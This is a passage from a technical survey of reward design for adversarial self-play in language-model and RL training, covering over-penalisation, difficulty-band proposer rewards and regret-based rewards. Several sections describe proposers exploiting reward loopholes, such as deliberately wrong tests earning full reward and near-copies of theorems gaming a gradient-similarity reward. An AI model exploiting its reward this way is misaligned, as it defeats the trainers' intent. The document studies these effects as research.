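The damage can also spread to other outputs. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that when GRPO penalizes wrong answers, right answers to the same question sometimes gain little probability or even lose some. The paper traces this to particular words in the wrong answers and reduces the penalty on those words. It tested only solvers, but an adversary's failed and successful attacks probably share much of their wording too, so penalizing an easy question could make the adversary less likely to produce attacks that work elsewhere.

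The cancellation also requires the adversary to produce each attack with its current parameters, whereas training systems often reuse outputs from a slightly older version. If μ is the older policy, the extra term becomes

c(q) · Σₐ μ(a | q) · ∇ log π(a | q)

This is zero while π equals μ but generally not after π has moved. The sum is the direction that brings π closer to μ, so a negative c(q) pushes π further away, and the push gets stronger as the gap widens. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) calls the effect of old negative samples a "destructive force" that drives logits towards minus infinity if nothing limits it. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that with old samples a constant shift in the baseline changes what the model learns as well as how noisy the updates are. Over-penalisation therefore does have an effect on average when the attacks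 are stale. Stopping early, adding a KL penalty towards the older policy, or discarding old samples limits this effect.

### When negative updates help

Negative updates are not always harmful. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues trained a policy that initially favored the worst of three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the value that minimizes noise in the updates, so both made the updates equally noisy. The lower baseline makes more updates positive, so the policy tends to repeat what it just did, and some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best action. The higher baseline makes more updates negative, and all 15 runs found the best action. In a larger test, where an agent had to cross four rooms to reach the best of three goals, higher baselines kept the policy's entropy up and tended to earn more reward, although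 the policies did not fully converge.

Language models can learn from their failures alone. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using only its wrong answers. Its accuracy on a standard test set rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.3% reached with GRPO, which also used the right answers. The model's entropy stayed close to its starting level.

Their explanation shows why an adversary might fare worse. When the model is nearly certain of a word, a negative update barely changes that word's probability, so grammar and formatting survive. This should protect an adversary too. But they also credit two other factors: the probability taken from a wrong answer can go to a plausible right one, and the updates stop once the model stops making that mistake. Neither helps an adversary with a hopeless question, because no other attack works better and the losses continue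 for as long as the trainer keeps supplying such questions.

Putting too much weight on failures can cause problems even when training solvers. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models on 25,000 programming problems and varied how heavily failures counted relative to successes. Extra weight on failures kept entropy high and produced fast early gains. Later the reward declined, the answers became less varied and ordinary GRPO caught up. Failed programs differ so much that their contributions to the update mostly cancelled out, leaving one shared direction that suppressed words unrelated to code. In the 7-billion-parameter model, up to 90% of the total change was in the output layer.

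The third step is therefore only sometimes true. Losses are most likely to damage an adversary when they outnumber its successes for a long time and nothing it could try would stop them. A steady supply of easy questions creates these conditions if the reward scores failed attacks below zero, or below a batch average.

### When the adversary writes the question

The proof doesn't apply to a proposer in the same way, because the question is the proposer's output. The amount c(q) can therefore differ between outputs, and adding it to the reward changes the expected update by the gradient of its average value, which is generally not zero.

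Suppose a proposer writes an easy question with probability 0.8, earning 0, and a medium one with probability 0.2, earning 0.75. Its average reward is 0.15. The expected update lowers the logit for easy questions by 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 and raises the logit for medium questions by 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. The proposer should learn this shift toward medium questions because it chose the difficulty. If the trainer had supplied the questions, the same two rewards would carry no information about the proposer's choices.

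Some games, such as Lu and colleagues', lie in between. The trainer gives the proposer an answer, such as Castle Drogo, and the proposer must write a question that leads to it. Some answers may be much harder than others to write a difficult question for. As in the proof, the part of the reward that depends only on the answer cancels out on average, so the proposer can learn only from the part that depends on the question's wording.

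Over-penalisation can still occur in the other sense of the definition, when punishment is so frequent that the proposer stops producing usable questions. The rewards for medium difficulty in the next section sometimes include penalties, so they carry the same risk.

### A penalty of 0.1

Lu and colleagues provide the clearest example of this collapse. In their game, a single model plays both roles with the help of a search engine. The proposer receives an answer, searches for related facts and writes a question. A filter rejects the question if it is badly formatted or very short, if it contains the answer, or if the proposer made no search. A model must also answer the question without searching, using the documents the proposer found mixed with four unrelated ones. If the question passes, the solver attempts it five times, and the proposer's reward is 1 − s.

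The proposer writes one question per answer and learns by REINFORCE without a baseline. Normally an invalid question earns 0, so it has no effect on the proposer. With this setting, the share of valid questions rose from near zero to about 50% in one of the main runs.

Lu and colleagues changed only the proposer's reward for questions that failed the filter, from 0 to −0.1. The proposer's average reward fell towards −0.1, its entropy rose steadily, and the share of valid questions dropped towards zero. They call this a "death spiral". The penalty pushes the proposer away from its current behavior, so its output becomes more random, and random output is more often invalid and earns more penalties.

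Meanwhile the solver's reward went up, but Lu and colleagues attribute the increase to overfitting. When the proposer supplied too few valid questions, the system filled the rest of the batch from a store of all the valid questions it had collected. As new questions ran out, the solver trained on the same old ones repeatedly.

The store of old questions doesn't explain the collapse by itself. In a separate comparison, Lu and colleagues used the same kind of store without the penalty, and the model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 22.3 to 44.4. Training the proposer on single samples isn't enough to cause the collapse either. When invalid questions earned 0, another model averaged 49.5 with a proposer that wrote one question per answer. GRPO with five questions per answer gave an average of 50.9, but each step took six times as long.

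Early in training nearly all questions are invalid, so with the penalty nearly every update pushes the proposer slightly away from whatever it just wrote. This may explain the collapse, and it fits the account of single losses above. The expected update alone would suggest the opposite result. If a valid question earns 0.4 on average, the penalty widens the difference in reward between valid and invalid questions from 0.4 to 0.5, so on average the proposer should learn to write valid questions faster. Other causes may have contributed, since Lu and colleagues' usual settings split each batch into two updates, so that the second uses slightly old samples, and training the solver changes the same parameters.

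A further run could distinguish between these explanations by rewarding valid questions with 1.1 − s and invalid ones with 0. This adds 0.1 to every reward, so the expected update would be the same as with the penalty, but no reward would be negative. If the proposer kept writing valid questions, the negative updates would be the cause. Lu and colleagues report no such run and tested only one size of penalty.

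This experiment penalized invalid questions, not easy ones. A valid question that the solver always got right earned 0, which was better than the penalty. The proposer also controlled whether its questions were valid, unlike an adversary that receives a question nobody could attack. The experiment therefore supports the claim that frequent small losses raise entropy until the output is useless, but it doesn't show that easy questions trigger this.

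### From a damaged adversary to a dominant defender

A defender can pull ahead of an adversary that has stopped improving, even if the adversary hasn't gotten worse. Lu and colleagues also trained a solver against a fixed proposer. The solver's reward quickly leveled off near 0.9, while its accuracy on two held-out benchmarks rose and then fell. Its final average over all seven benchmarks was 44.2, compared with 41.5 before training and 49.5 when both roles learned. Something similar should happen if over-penalisation merely stalls the adversary.

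More severe damage has different effects in different games. If the adversary only adds hints and the hints are useless, the defender gets roughly the original question, and training becomes ordinary practice that takes extra compute. If the adversary writes the questions and a filter removes the invalid ones, the defender runs out of new questions, as in the penalty experiment. Without a filter, the unusable questions would reach the defender, and the adversary would dominate instead.

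The fourth step can also feed back into the second. A stronger defender resists attacks on more of the questions, so a reward that counts failed attacks as losses punishes the adversary more often, just as the adversary is falling behind.

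## Rewarding questions of medium difficulty

A proposer controls how hard its questions are, so designers can reward it for the difficulty that helps the solver most. The plain reward 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, is highest for questions that no one can answer. A difficulty-band reward is high for questions that the solver gets right some of the time, and low for those it always or never gets right. This reward needs no difficulty schedule, because the reward for a question falls as the solver masters it.

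### The formulas

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a reward rule that several later systems reuse. In one type of task, the proposer writes a short program and an input, Python runs the program, and the solver has to predict the output. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, but it earns 0 if the solver always or never gets the task right, because neither extreme leaves much to learn. *More* (2026) uses the same rule with eight attempts per task.

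Many subjects have no program that can compute the right answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had the solver answer each mathematics question ten times and treated the most common answer as correct. If p̂ is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the proposer earns

1 − 2 |p̂ − 1/2|

This reward is highest when exactly half the attempts agree. Because p̂ measures agreement rather than correctness, a solver that gives the same wrong answer in all ten attempts has p̂ = 1.

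*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also uses agreement, here among four attempts, but its reward is all or nothing. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all attempts match the most common answer, and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the proposer also writes five tests and earns 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them.

In *SPICE*, a system by Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), the proposer writes questions from web documents that the solver can't see, and takes the answer key from the document. The solver makes eight attempts. If v = s(1 − s), the proposer earns

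exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

and an invalid question earns −0.1.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, the bug-planting agent's reward depends on s, the fraction of solver attempts that fix the bug. The reward is 1 − (1 + α)s when s is between 0 and 1, and −α when s is exactly 0 or 1, with α = 0.8. A bug that fails the automatic consistency checks earns −1.

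The table compares the rewards for valid questions. For R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models, s is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer.

| Reward | s = 0 | s = 1/8 | s = 1/2 | s = 7/8 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 1 − s | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
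| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.1 | −0.575 | −0.8 |

Agreement can never be zero, because the most common answer always matches itself. In their arithmetic and algebra experiments, Chen and colleagues therefore counted a question as too hard if no two attempts agreed. With eight attempts, this would change the entry at 1/8 from 1 to 0.

In Self-play SWE-RL, the proposer's reward turns negative once the solve rate passes 1/1.8, or about 0.56. With eight attempts, the proposer gets a negative reward for any bug that the solver repairs five times or more. This is less harsh than it looks, because the reward for a valid bug is exactly 1.8 times Absolute Zero's reward, minus 0.8, so both formulas rank valid bugs in the same order. They differ in how heavily they penalize an invalid proposal relative to a valid one. Rescaled to match Absolute Zero,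 the −1 for an invalid bug becomes −0.11, whereas Absolute Zero uses −1.

Since v − 0.25 equals −(s − 1/2)², SPICE's reward simplifies to exp(−(s − 1/2)⁴ / 0.02). The fourth power makes the reward nearly flat around s = 1/2. A question with three right answers out of eight gets a reward of 0.99 and one with two gets 0.82, so the proposer has little incentive to aim for exactly one half.

### Why the middle teaches more

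If an attempt earns 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, the average reward is s. A right attempt lies 1 − s above this average and a wrong one lies s below it, so the variance is

s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s)

The variance is zero when the solve rate is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when the solve rate is one half. As calculated earlier, the strength of the solver's update is the square root of the variance under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, or the variance itself if the algorithm doesn't. At a solve rate of 1/8, the update has 66% of its maximum strength with the division and 44% without it.

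Questions with solve rates of 1/8 and 7/8 have the same variance, so the argument favors neither, but the solver has seven times as much left to gain on the harder one. This is a reason to prefer Absolute Zero's formula, which gives the harder question the higher reward. To reward both a strong update and room for improvement, a designer could multiply s(1 − s) by 1 − s, which would make the best solve rate 1/3. The theory doesn't determine how much weight each consideration should get.

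Liu and colleagues compared four rewards in the same system, using a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 35.8 on eleven benchmarks before training. Its average rose to 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 41.4 with an all-or-nothing band, 43.6 with R-Zero's reward and 44.9 with SPICE's own reward. The real gaps are probably smaller, because recalculating the averages from the separate ones they report for seven mathematics and four general benchmarks gives 41.9, 42.4, 44.1 and 44.9, in the same order. The ranking is unchanged, so the comparison favors a smooth reward centered on one half, but they don't report repeated runs.

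### How the number of attempts sets a target

Absolute Zero's reward appears to favor the hardest question that the solver can still answer. The trainer can't observe the true solve rate, however, and has to estimate it from a few attempts. Let p be the solver's true chance of success on a question. With eight attempts, the average of 1 − s is 1 − p. This includes a reward of 1 for the cases in which all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁸. Absolute Zero pays 0 in those cases, so the expected reward is

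(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)⁷ = 1/8, or p ≈ 0.26, where the expected reward is 0.65. Although a measured solve rate of 1/8 earns the most, a proposer that aims at p = 1/8 can expect a reward of only 0.53, because all eight attempts at such a question fail 34% of the time.

The target solve rate therefore depends on the number of attempts at each question. With G attempts, the best solve rate is p = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)), which is 0.37 for four attempts, 0.17 for 16 and 0.06 for 64. A team that doubled the number of attempts just to get more accurate estimates would also be rewarding harder questions. Among valid bugs, Self-play SWE-RL has the same optimum as Absolute Zero, because its reward is a rescaled version of the same formula.

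Sampling affects the symmetric rewards differently. Their target stays at one half, but their cutoffs become less sharp. If the trainer applied the all-or-nothing band to right and wrong answers from four attempts, the expected reward would be 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴, which is 0.88 when p is one half, 0.68 at one quarter and 0.34 at one tenth. The band would therefore favor the middle gradually. More attempts flatten the curve, and with eight, a question at one quarter already has an expected reward of 0.90.

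The proposer also has to learn from a noisy score. If the solver has a one-half chance of solving a problem, it gets three, four or five right answers in eight attempts only 71% of the time. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* reports a test that may show the effect of this noise. In one run, the bug-planter's reward depended only on whether the bug passed the consistency checks. The full reward, which also used the solve rate, had only a "slight and largely negligible advantage". The paper suggests that the proposer can't learn what made a bug hard from a single noisy number, and that overly easy or hard bugs waste effort but don't otherwise harm the solver.

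### Questions that only look medium

A question can also have a solve rate of one half and teach the solver nothing. Suppose a question has two readings with different answers, and the solver picks a reading at random. This question fits a one-half target perfectly. With R-Zero's ten attempts, it earns an average reward of 0.75, about the same as a sound question that the solver gets right half the time. But the solver can't improve on the ambiguous question by reasoning better. R-Zero uses the most common answer as the answer key, so training would reward whichever reading the solver happened to pick more often.

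Huang and colleagues remove some bad questions by training the solver only on those where three to seven of the ten attempts give the most common answer. This filter discards a confusing question if the answers are scattered, since p̂ is only 0.1 when all ten differ. But a question with two equally likely readings passes the filter 89% of the time.

Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem for rewards that favor harder questions. A solver that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, Absolute Zero's reward for such a question averages 0.65, almost exactly the highest possible average. SPICE's reward averages 0.68, compared with 0.91 for a question the solver gets right half the time. Since SPICE includes four-option questions, guessing may be one reason why Absolute Zero's reward did worst in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, though they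 didn't test this. The original Absolute Zero has no multiple-choice questions, and it accepts only programs that give the same output every time, so the correct answer can't be random.

The programming reward in *Self-Questioning Language Models* also has a loophole. If the proposer gets one of its five tests wrong, a solver that writes a correct program passes only the other four and scores 0.8, so the proposer earns the full reward as long as it keeps making such mistakes. The paper acknowledges that the system has no safeguard to ensure that questions are reasonable.

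The entropy collapse described earlier causes the opposite problem, because it leaves no questions of medium difficulty to reward. The penalty for invalid questions can still teach the proposer to write valid ones, but not better ones.

Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, try to keep a signal by adding a reward for disagreement among three solvers: a trained 4-billion-parameter model, the same model with more random sampling, and a smaller model from another family. Each solver's answer is the one it produces most often in ten attempts. The extra reward is 0 if all three answers agree and highest if all three differ. A question can therefore earn a reward even if each solver is certain of its answer.

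Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 44.35% to 45.69%, while accuracy on school-level problems fell by 0.6 points. The improved solver had an extra round of training that the R-Zero baseline did not, which may explain part of the gain. The experiment also doesn't show that disagreement prevents a collapse, because the ordinary uncertainty reward stayed at about 0.20 throughout the eight batches. And an ambiguous question can make three solvers disagree as easily as it can make one solver uncertain.

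### A learned curriculum that did worse than a fixed dataset

A student project tested s(1 − s) as a reward on Countdown, the arithmetic game that Allen and Stäblein also used, in a setup that excluded ambiguous and impossible questions. The solver was a model with half a billion parameters. The proposer was a tiny network that chose only how many numbers to use, how large they were and how large the target was. A program then generated solvable problems that fit those choices. The solver attempted each problem 16 times, and the proposer earned s(1 − s) plus a small bonus for varying its choices.

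The table shows the average accuracy on 50 held-out problems for four sources of training problems.

| Source of problems | Accuracy | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 59.0% | 100 |
| Settings chosen at random | 49.4% | 85 |
| Hand-made schedule from easy to hard | 44.1% | 56 |
| Learned proposer | 40.5% | 100 |

The learned curriculum came last and got worse with training, falling from 48.9% at step 25 to 47.6% at step 44 and 40.5% at step 100. By the final third of the run, the proposer was choosing the same hard setting every time. The formula has no term to prevent this because it scores each question separately. A proposer that has found a good setting gains nothing by trying others, so the solver gets too narrow a range of problems.

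Making the variety bonus ten or thirty times larger stopped the collapse and raised accuracy to about 51%. Also drawing half of each batch from the fixed dataset raised accuracy to 58.3%, about the same as using the dataset alone. With only 50 test problems, small differences could be due to chance, but the 18-point gap between the learned curriculum and the dataset is hard to explain that way.

The hand-made schedule was no better, reaching 44.1% after 56 steps, compared with 47.6% after 44 steps for the learned curriculum. The project is therefore evidence against using s(1 − s) alone, though it doesn't show that designers can set a better schedule themselves. Varied questions also helped in R-Zero. When Huang and colleagues removed its penalty for similar questions in the same batch, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.07 to 45.76.

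### Rewarding where a question moves the solver

A solver can learn very different things from two questions with the same solve rate. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which presents a system that trains models to use tools on images, raises this objection to R-Zero's reward. Uncertainty measures how confused the solver is, but not whether a question requires a tool or would help the solver learn to use one.

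*CompassPlay* (2026), from September 2026, replaces the difficulty score with an estimate of whether a question helps with chosen target problems. The method uses gradients, the lists of parameter changes that training would make. For each question, the trainer calculates two of them:

1. The candidate gradient g comes from the solver's loss on a verified solution to the new question. The loss is low when the solver gives that solution a high probability.
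2. The reference gradient g_ref comes from the solver's average loss on solutions to the target problems.

If training takes a small step of size η against g, the loss on the target problems falls by approximately

η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩

where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. A positive value means that training on the question should also help with the target problems. But this number grows with the length of g, so a question could score well just by producing a large gradient. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths and uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from −1 to 1. For example, if g = (3, 4) and g_ref = (1, 0), the inner product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. Making g ten times longer raises the inner product to 30 and leaves the cosine at 0.6.

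The trainer recalculates both gradients as the solver changes, so the reward adapts during training. Difficulty still matters, because only questions with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 can earn the cosine reward.

The main experiment used Absolute Zero's coding game with a 7-billion-parameter model. The target problems were 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, and the proposer never saw these problems. The table shows average accuracy over the last quarter of 200 training steps, with the standard deviation across three runs where available.

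| Proposer reward | Coding, 3 benchmarks | Mathematics, 5 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No proposer training (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9% ± 0.7 | 47.7% ± 1.1 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% ± 0.2 | 50.4% ± 2.9 |

CompassPlay scored 1.5 points higher than the difficulty reward on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics. The coding result is clearer, because the mathematics gain is smaller than the spread across CompassPlay's runs. Compared with no proposer training, the difficulty reward raised the coding score by 1.9 points but did not raise the mathematics score.

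The extra gradients lengthen each step from 163 to 222 seconds. A full run took 95 GPU-hours on average, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. With 69 GPU-hours each, CompassPlay led by only 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics, and at 40 GPU-hours it was behind on both. It also had information that Absolute Zero lacked, since its reward used 32 solved mathematics problems. CompassPlay still needs much less compute than measuring the benefit directly by training copies of the solver on different sets of questions. The paper's reimplementation of that approach took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and gave worse results, although it was run only once.

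A second experiment used Lean proofs and the 3,323 theorems from Bailey and colleagues' work. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from the proof of that theorem. This created a shortcut, because a renamed copy of the theorem has almost the same proof, so its gradient points in almost the same direction. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible questions were near-copies. That share fell below 0.5% when the reward was multiplied by one minus the share of words that the question had in common with the original.

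With this correction, CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as training with the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. The reduction is large partly because progress is so slow late in training. After 150 iterations, CompassPlay had proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. Each method had only one run.

### What designers still choose by hand

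Difficulty-band rewards can replace the timetable in a hand-tuned curriculum. The best direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested saved versions of each player against a fixed opponent from step 200. The fixed solver answered 55% of the questions correctly at first, but only 35% of those the proposer wrote at the end of training. On the fixed proposer's questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers. The proposer had learned to write harder questions as the solver improved, without a preset schedule.

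But designers still choose the target difficulty, perhaps without noticing, when they set the number of attempts. They also set the width of the band. Huang and colleagues chose the range of three to seven matching answers in advance, following earlier work. Without this filter, R-Zero's average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 on mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 on general reasoning. The bonus for variety in the student project mattered even more. CompassPlay needs someone to choose the target problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they also had to revise their prompts by hand to keep the questions usable.

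The right size for a penalty depends on the rest of the algorithm. SPICE gives an invalid question −0.1, the same penalty that led to the collapse in Lu and colleagues' search game, yet it improved over 640 training steps. One important difference is that SPICE subtracts the average reward of questions written from the same document. If most of those questions are invalid, the average is close to −0.1, so an invalid question has an advantage near zero and a valid question has a higher one. Lu and colleagues subtracted no baseline, which fits the explanation that repeated negative updates caused the collapse, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

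It is also unclear how much of the solver's improvement comes from rewarding the proposer. Across four models in R-Zero, solvers scored 1.5 to 4.9 points higher in mathematics with a trained proposer than with an untrained one. Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect on three-digit multiplication, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 93.4% without proposer updates and to 94.8% with an update every five steps. Updating the proposer mattered more on programming problems, where accuracy rose from 32.0% to 34.3% without updates and to 39.1% with them.

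In that system, the proposer's questions still change when its updates are skipped, because both roles share parameters and training the solver also changes the proposer. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* makes the same point about its run without solve-rate feedback, in which the bugs could still change as the shared model improved. Some of the automatic curriculum may therefore come from the shared parameters rather than the difficulty reward.

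## Rewarding the difference an attack makes

A difficulty-band reward gives little or nothing for a question that the solver always fails, because the solve rate alone doesn't distinguish an impossible question from one that is slightly too hard. But if a second player completes the same task, the task is possible. Similarly, if the defender does better without an attack than with it, the attack probably caused the difference. Several systems therefore reward the adversary for the gap between the defender's result and a reference result, such as the second player's result or the defender's own result without the attack.

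### Alice's time and Bob's time

Asymmetric self-play, the game in which Alice sets tasks for Bob, uses Alice's own performance as the reference. Alice acts for t_A steps and then hands over to Bob, who needs t_B steps to repeat or undo what she did. Sukhbaatar and colleagues give them these rewards:

Alice's reward = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob's reward = −γ · t_B

The constant γ only scales the rewards. Bob earns more by finishing sooner, and Alice earns more the longer Bob takes compared with her. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. With a limit of 80 steps and γ = 1, a task that takes Alice 10 steps and that Bob fails gives t_B = 70, so she earns 60. If the task takes her 30 steps and Bob fails, she earns only 20. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't complete, which is probably only just beyond his current ability.

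The subtraction alone doesn't exclude impossible tasks. If Alice could break something in one step that Bob could never repair, she would earn 78. Sukhbaatar and colleagues avoid this by restricting the game to environments that are nearly reversible or that can be reset to their starting state, where Alice's demonstration proves that the task is possible. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) describes a later version in which Alice earns a reward if Bob fails, so only her demonstration rules out impossible tasks.

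Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in a simplified setting with finitely many states and no randomness in the environment, Alice always earns zero at equilibrium, where neither player can improve alone. If she earned more on some task, Bob would be taking longer than necessary and could improve. They also argue that Bob must then know the fastest route between any two states, because Alice could earn a reward by proposing any route on which he was slow. In this game, an adversary that earns nothing can therefore be a sign that training has succeeded.

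But Alice can also earn zero because she has stopped finding the tasks that Bob can't do. If Bob matches her time on everything she currently proposes, all her rewards are equal and she has nothing to learn from. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested a version in which Alice chose Bob's starting positions in a maze. It performed very poorly, and Alice often got stuck on a poor set of positions. The paper attributes this partly to the continuous movements in this maze. Alice drew her actions from a bell curve, which has only one peak, so she couldn't favor several very different actions at once, as she could with discrete actions.

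Held and colleagues argued in 2017 that the game is inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this argument depends on Bob's policy changing suddenly relative to Alice's, which they considered unlikely in practice. Alice getting stuck is a different problem, because it requires no sudden change by either player.

### Regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced the demonstration with a third player. In their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the adversary builds an environment, such as a maze. The defender, which they call the protagonist, and a second agent, the antagonist, both attempt it. The adversary and the antagonist are on the same side, and both earn the regret:

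regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

Here U is an agent's total reward in that environment. In decision theory, regret is the best available payoff minus the payoff someone actually got, so the antagonist's score stands in for the best available payoff.

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an unsolvable maze gives the adversary a reward of 0 − 0 = 0, and a trivial one gives 1 − 1 = 0. The adversary earns 1 only if the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails. A pure "minimax" adversary, whose reward is the negative of the protagonist's score, would get its highest reward from the unsolvable maze.

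Regret is also highest for the easiest task that only the antagonist can complete, as long as faster solutions earn more. Suppose each step multiplies the final reward by 0.99, and the protagonist fails to solve either of two mazes. The regret is 0.90 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 10 steps and 0.61 for one that takes it 50 steps. Once the protagonist learns to solve the short maze, the adversary has to build longer ones.

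In training, each agent makes several attempts, and Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. They found that this reduced noise. But it also makes the estimate positive when the two agents are equally good. If both have the same chance p of success and each makes N attempts, the expected estimate is

(1 − (1 − p)^N) − p = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^N

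This equals the expected value of Absolute Zero's difficulty-band reward for N attempts. With eight attempts each, it is highest for tasks that both agents solve about 26% of the time. The estimated regret therefore rewards both a difference in ability and intermediate difficulty.

Dennis and colleagues trained some agents with PAIRED, some with a minimax adversary and some on randomly generated mazes, then tested them all on new mazes designed by a person. On one called Labyrinth, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, the minimax agents in 10% and the agents trained on random mazes in 0%. On another called Maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%, in the same order. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each.

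In a second experiment, similar to the one by Pinto and colleagues, an adversary twisted the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper. Over the first 300 iterations, the experimenters raised the limit on the adversary's strength from a tenth of the agent's strength to all of it. After that, the minimax adversary drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable, because it would have earned nothing if the antagonist had failed too. This is good evidence that a difference reward can prevent an adversary from dominating even when the limit on its strength isn't carefully tuned.

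### When the second agent is a poor reference

PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the protagonist with another learner, the antagonist, rather than with the best possible agent. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret if the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, and the adversary and antagonist also can't gain by changing together. Without the second condition, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which guarantees very little if the antagonist is weak.

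Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, point out that an antagonist that stops improving leaves the adversary unable to train the protagonist any further. Their system, which builds practice websites, lets whichever agent scored higher serve as the antagonist:

regret = max(R_A, R_P) − ½ (R_A + R_P)

This equals half the absolute difference between the two scores, so the adversary earns a reward if either agent is ahead. It still earns nothing if both fail completely, so Gur and colleagues added a separate term that rewards the adversary for building more complex websites when the agents succeed and penalizes it for doing so when they fail.

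Early in training, when both agents are unskilled, the adversary's reward is close to zero for nearly every task. Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) describe this problem in *It Takes Four to Tango* and note that regret can also do harm if the two agents' abilities diverge too quickly. To address both problems, they use two adversaries. One earns agent A's score minus agent B's and the other earns the reverse, so each agent gets some tasks chosen to suit it and others chosen to defeat it.

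*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a car-racing game in which the antagonist got so far ahead that the protagonist never recovered. Early in training, the adversary found tracks that exploited the protagonist's weaknesses. After two million training steps, the tracks became much simpler, but the antagonist still did well on them while the protagonist did not. After five million steps, the protagonist couldn't drive round simple circular tracks that the antagonist drove easily, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

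In theory, a weak driver should practice on simple tracks, and using regret to choose tracks correctly led to simple ones. The failure shows that choosing tasks at the right level isn't enough if the defender has already learned habits that prevent it from finding a solution. As one remedy, Mediratta and colleagues trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, which by construction can already do the task. They also found that the adversary's entropy collapsed in mazes, where it had to set more than 169 parameters before it received any reward, and they added a bonus for higher entropy. With such changes, PAIRED matched or exceeded the best competing methods in several environments.

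Other researchers replaced the antagonist with Prioritized Level Replay because training an antagonist is inefficient, according to *PACE* (2026). This method stores earlier environments, or levels, and replays those with the highest estimated regret. Regret has to be estimated because calculating it requires the optimal policy, which is unknown in complex environments (*TRACED*, 2025). One common estimate is the highest score the agent has ever achieved on a level minus the score its value network predicts.

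Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested this substitute and another on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. Neither reliably picked out the levels that the agent solved only some of the time. Across the methods they studied, the substitutes tended to follow the success rate, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. True regret worked well in the settings where the researchers could calculate it, which suggests that the estimates were the main problem. Selecting levels by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, did better than the existing methods in four sets of environments. This quantity is also the variance behind the difficulty-band rewards.

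Even exact regret has a weakness, which Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call stagnation. Suppose a maze begins with a choice between two identical corridors, only one of which leads to the exit before time runs out. An agent that knew the maze would always choose correctly, so an agent that has to guess has a high regret that training can't remove. The adversary can then keep proposing such mazes instead of ones on which the agent could still improve. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) gives this as one reason to replace regret with p(1 − p). But p(1 − p) is also at its maximum when the agent guesses correctly half the time, so the replacement doesn't solve the problem for mazes where the agent can only guess.

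The reference can also be the solver's own performance before training on the adversary's questions. SOAR, a compute-intensive method that *CompassPlay* tested for comparison, trains copies of the solver on groups of questions. Every question in a group receives the same reward, which is the copy's gain in accuracy on reference problems. In the test, each step required 16 extra training runs, but the 256 questions received only two to four different reward values.

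### The clean success rate as the reference

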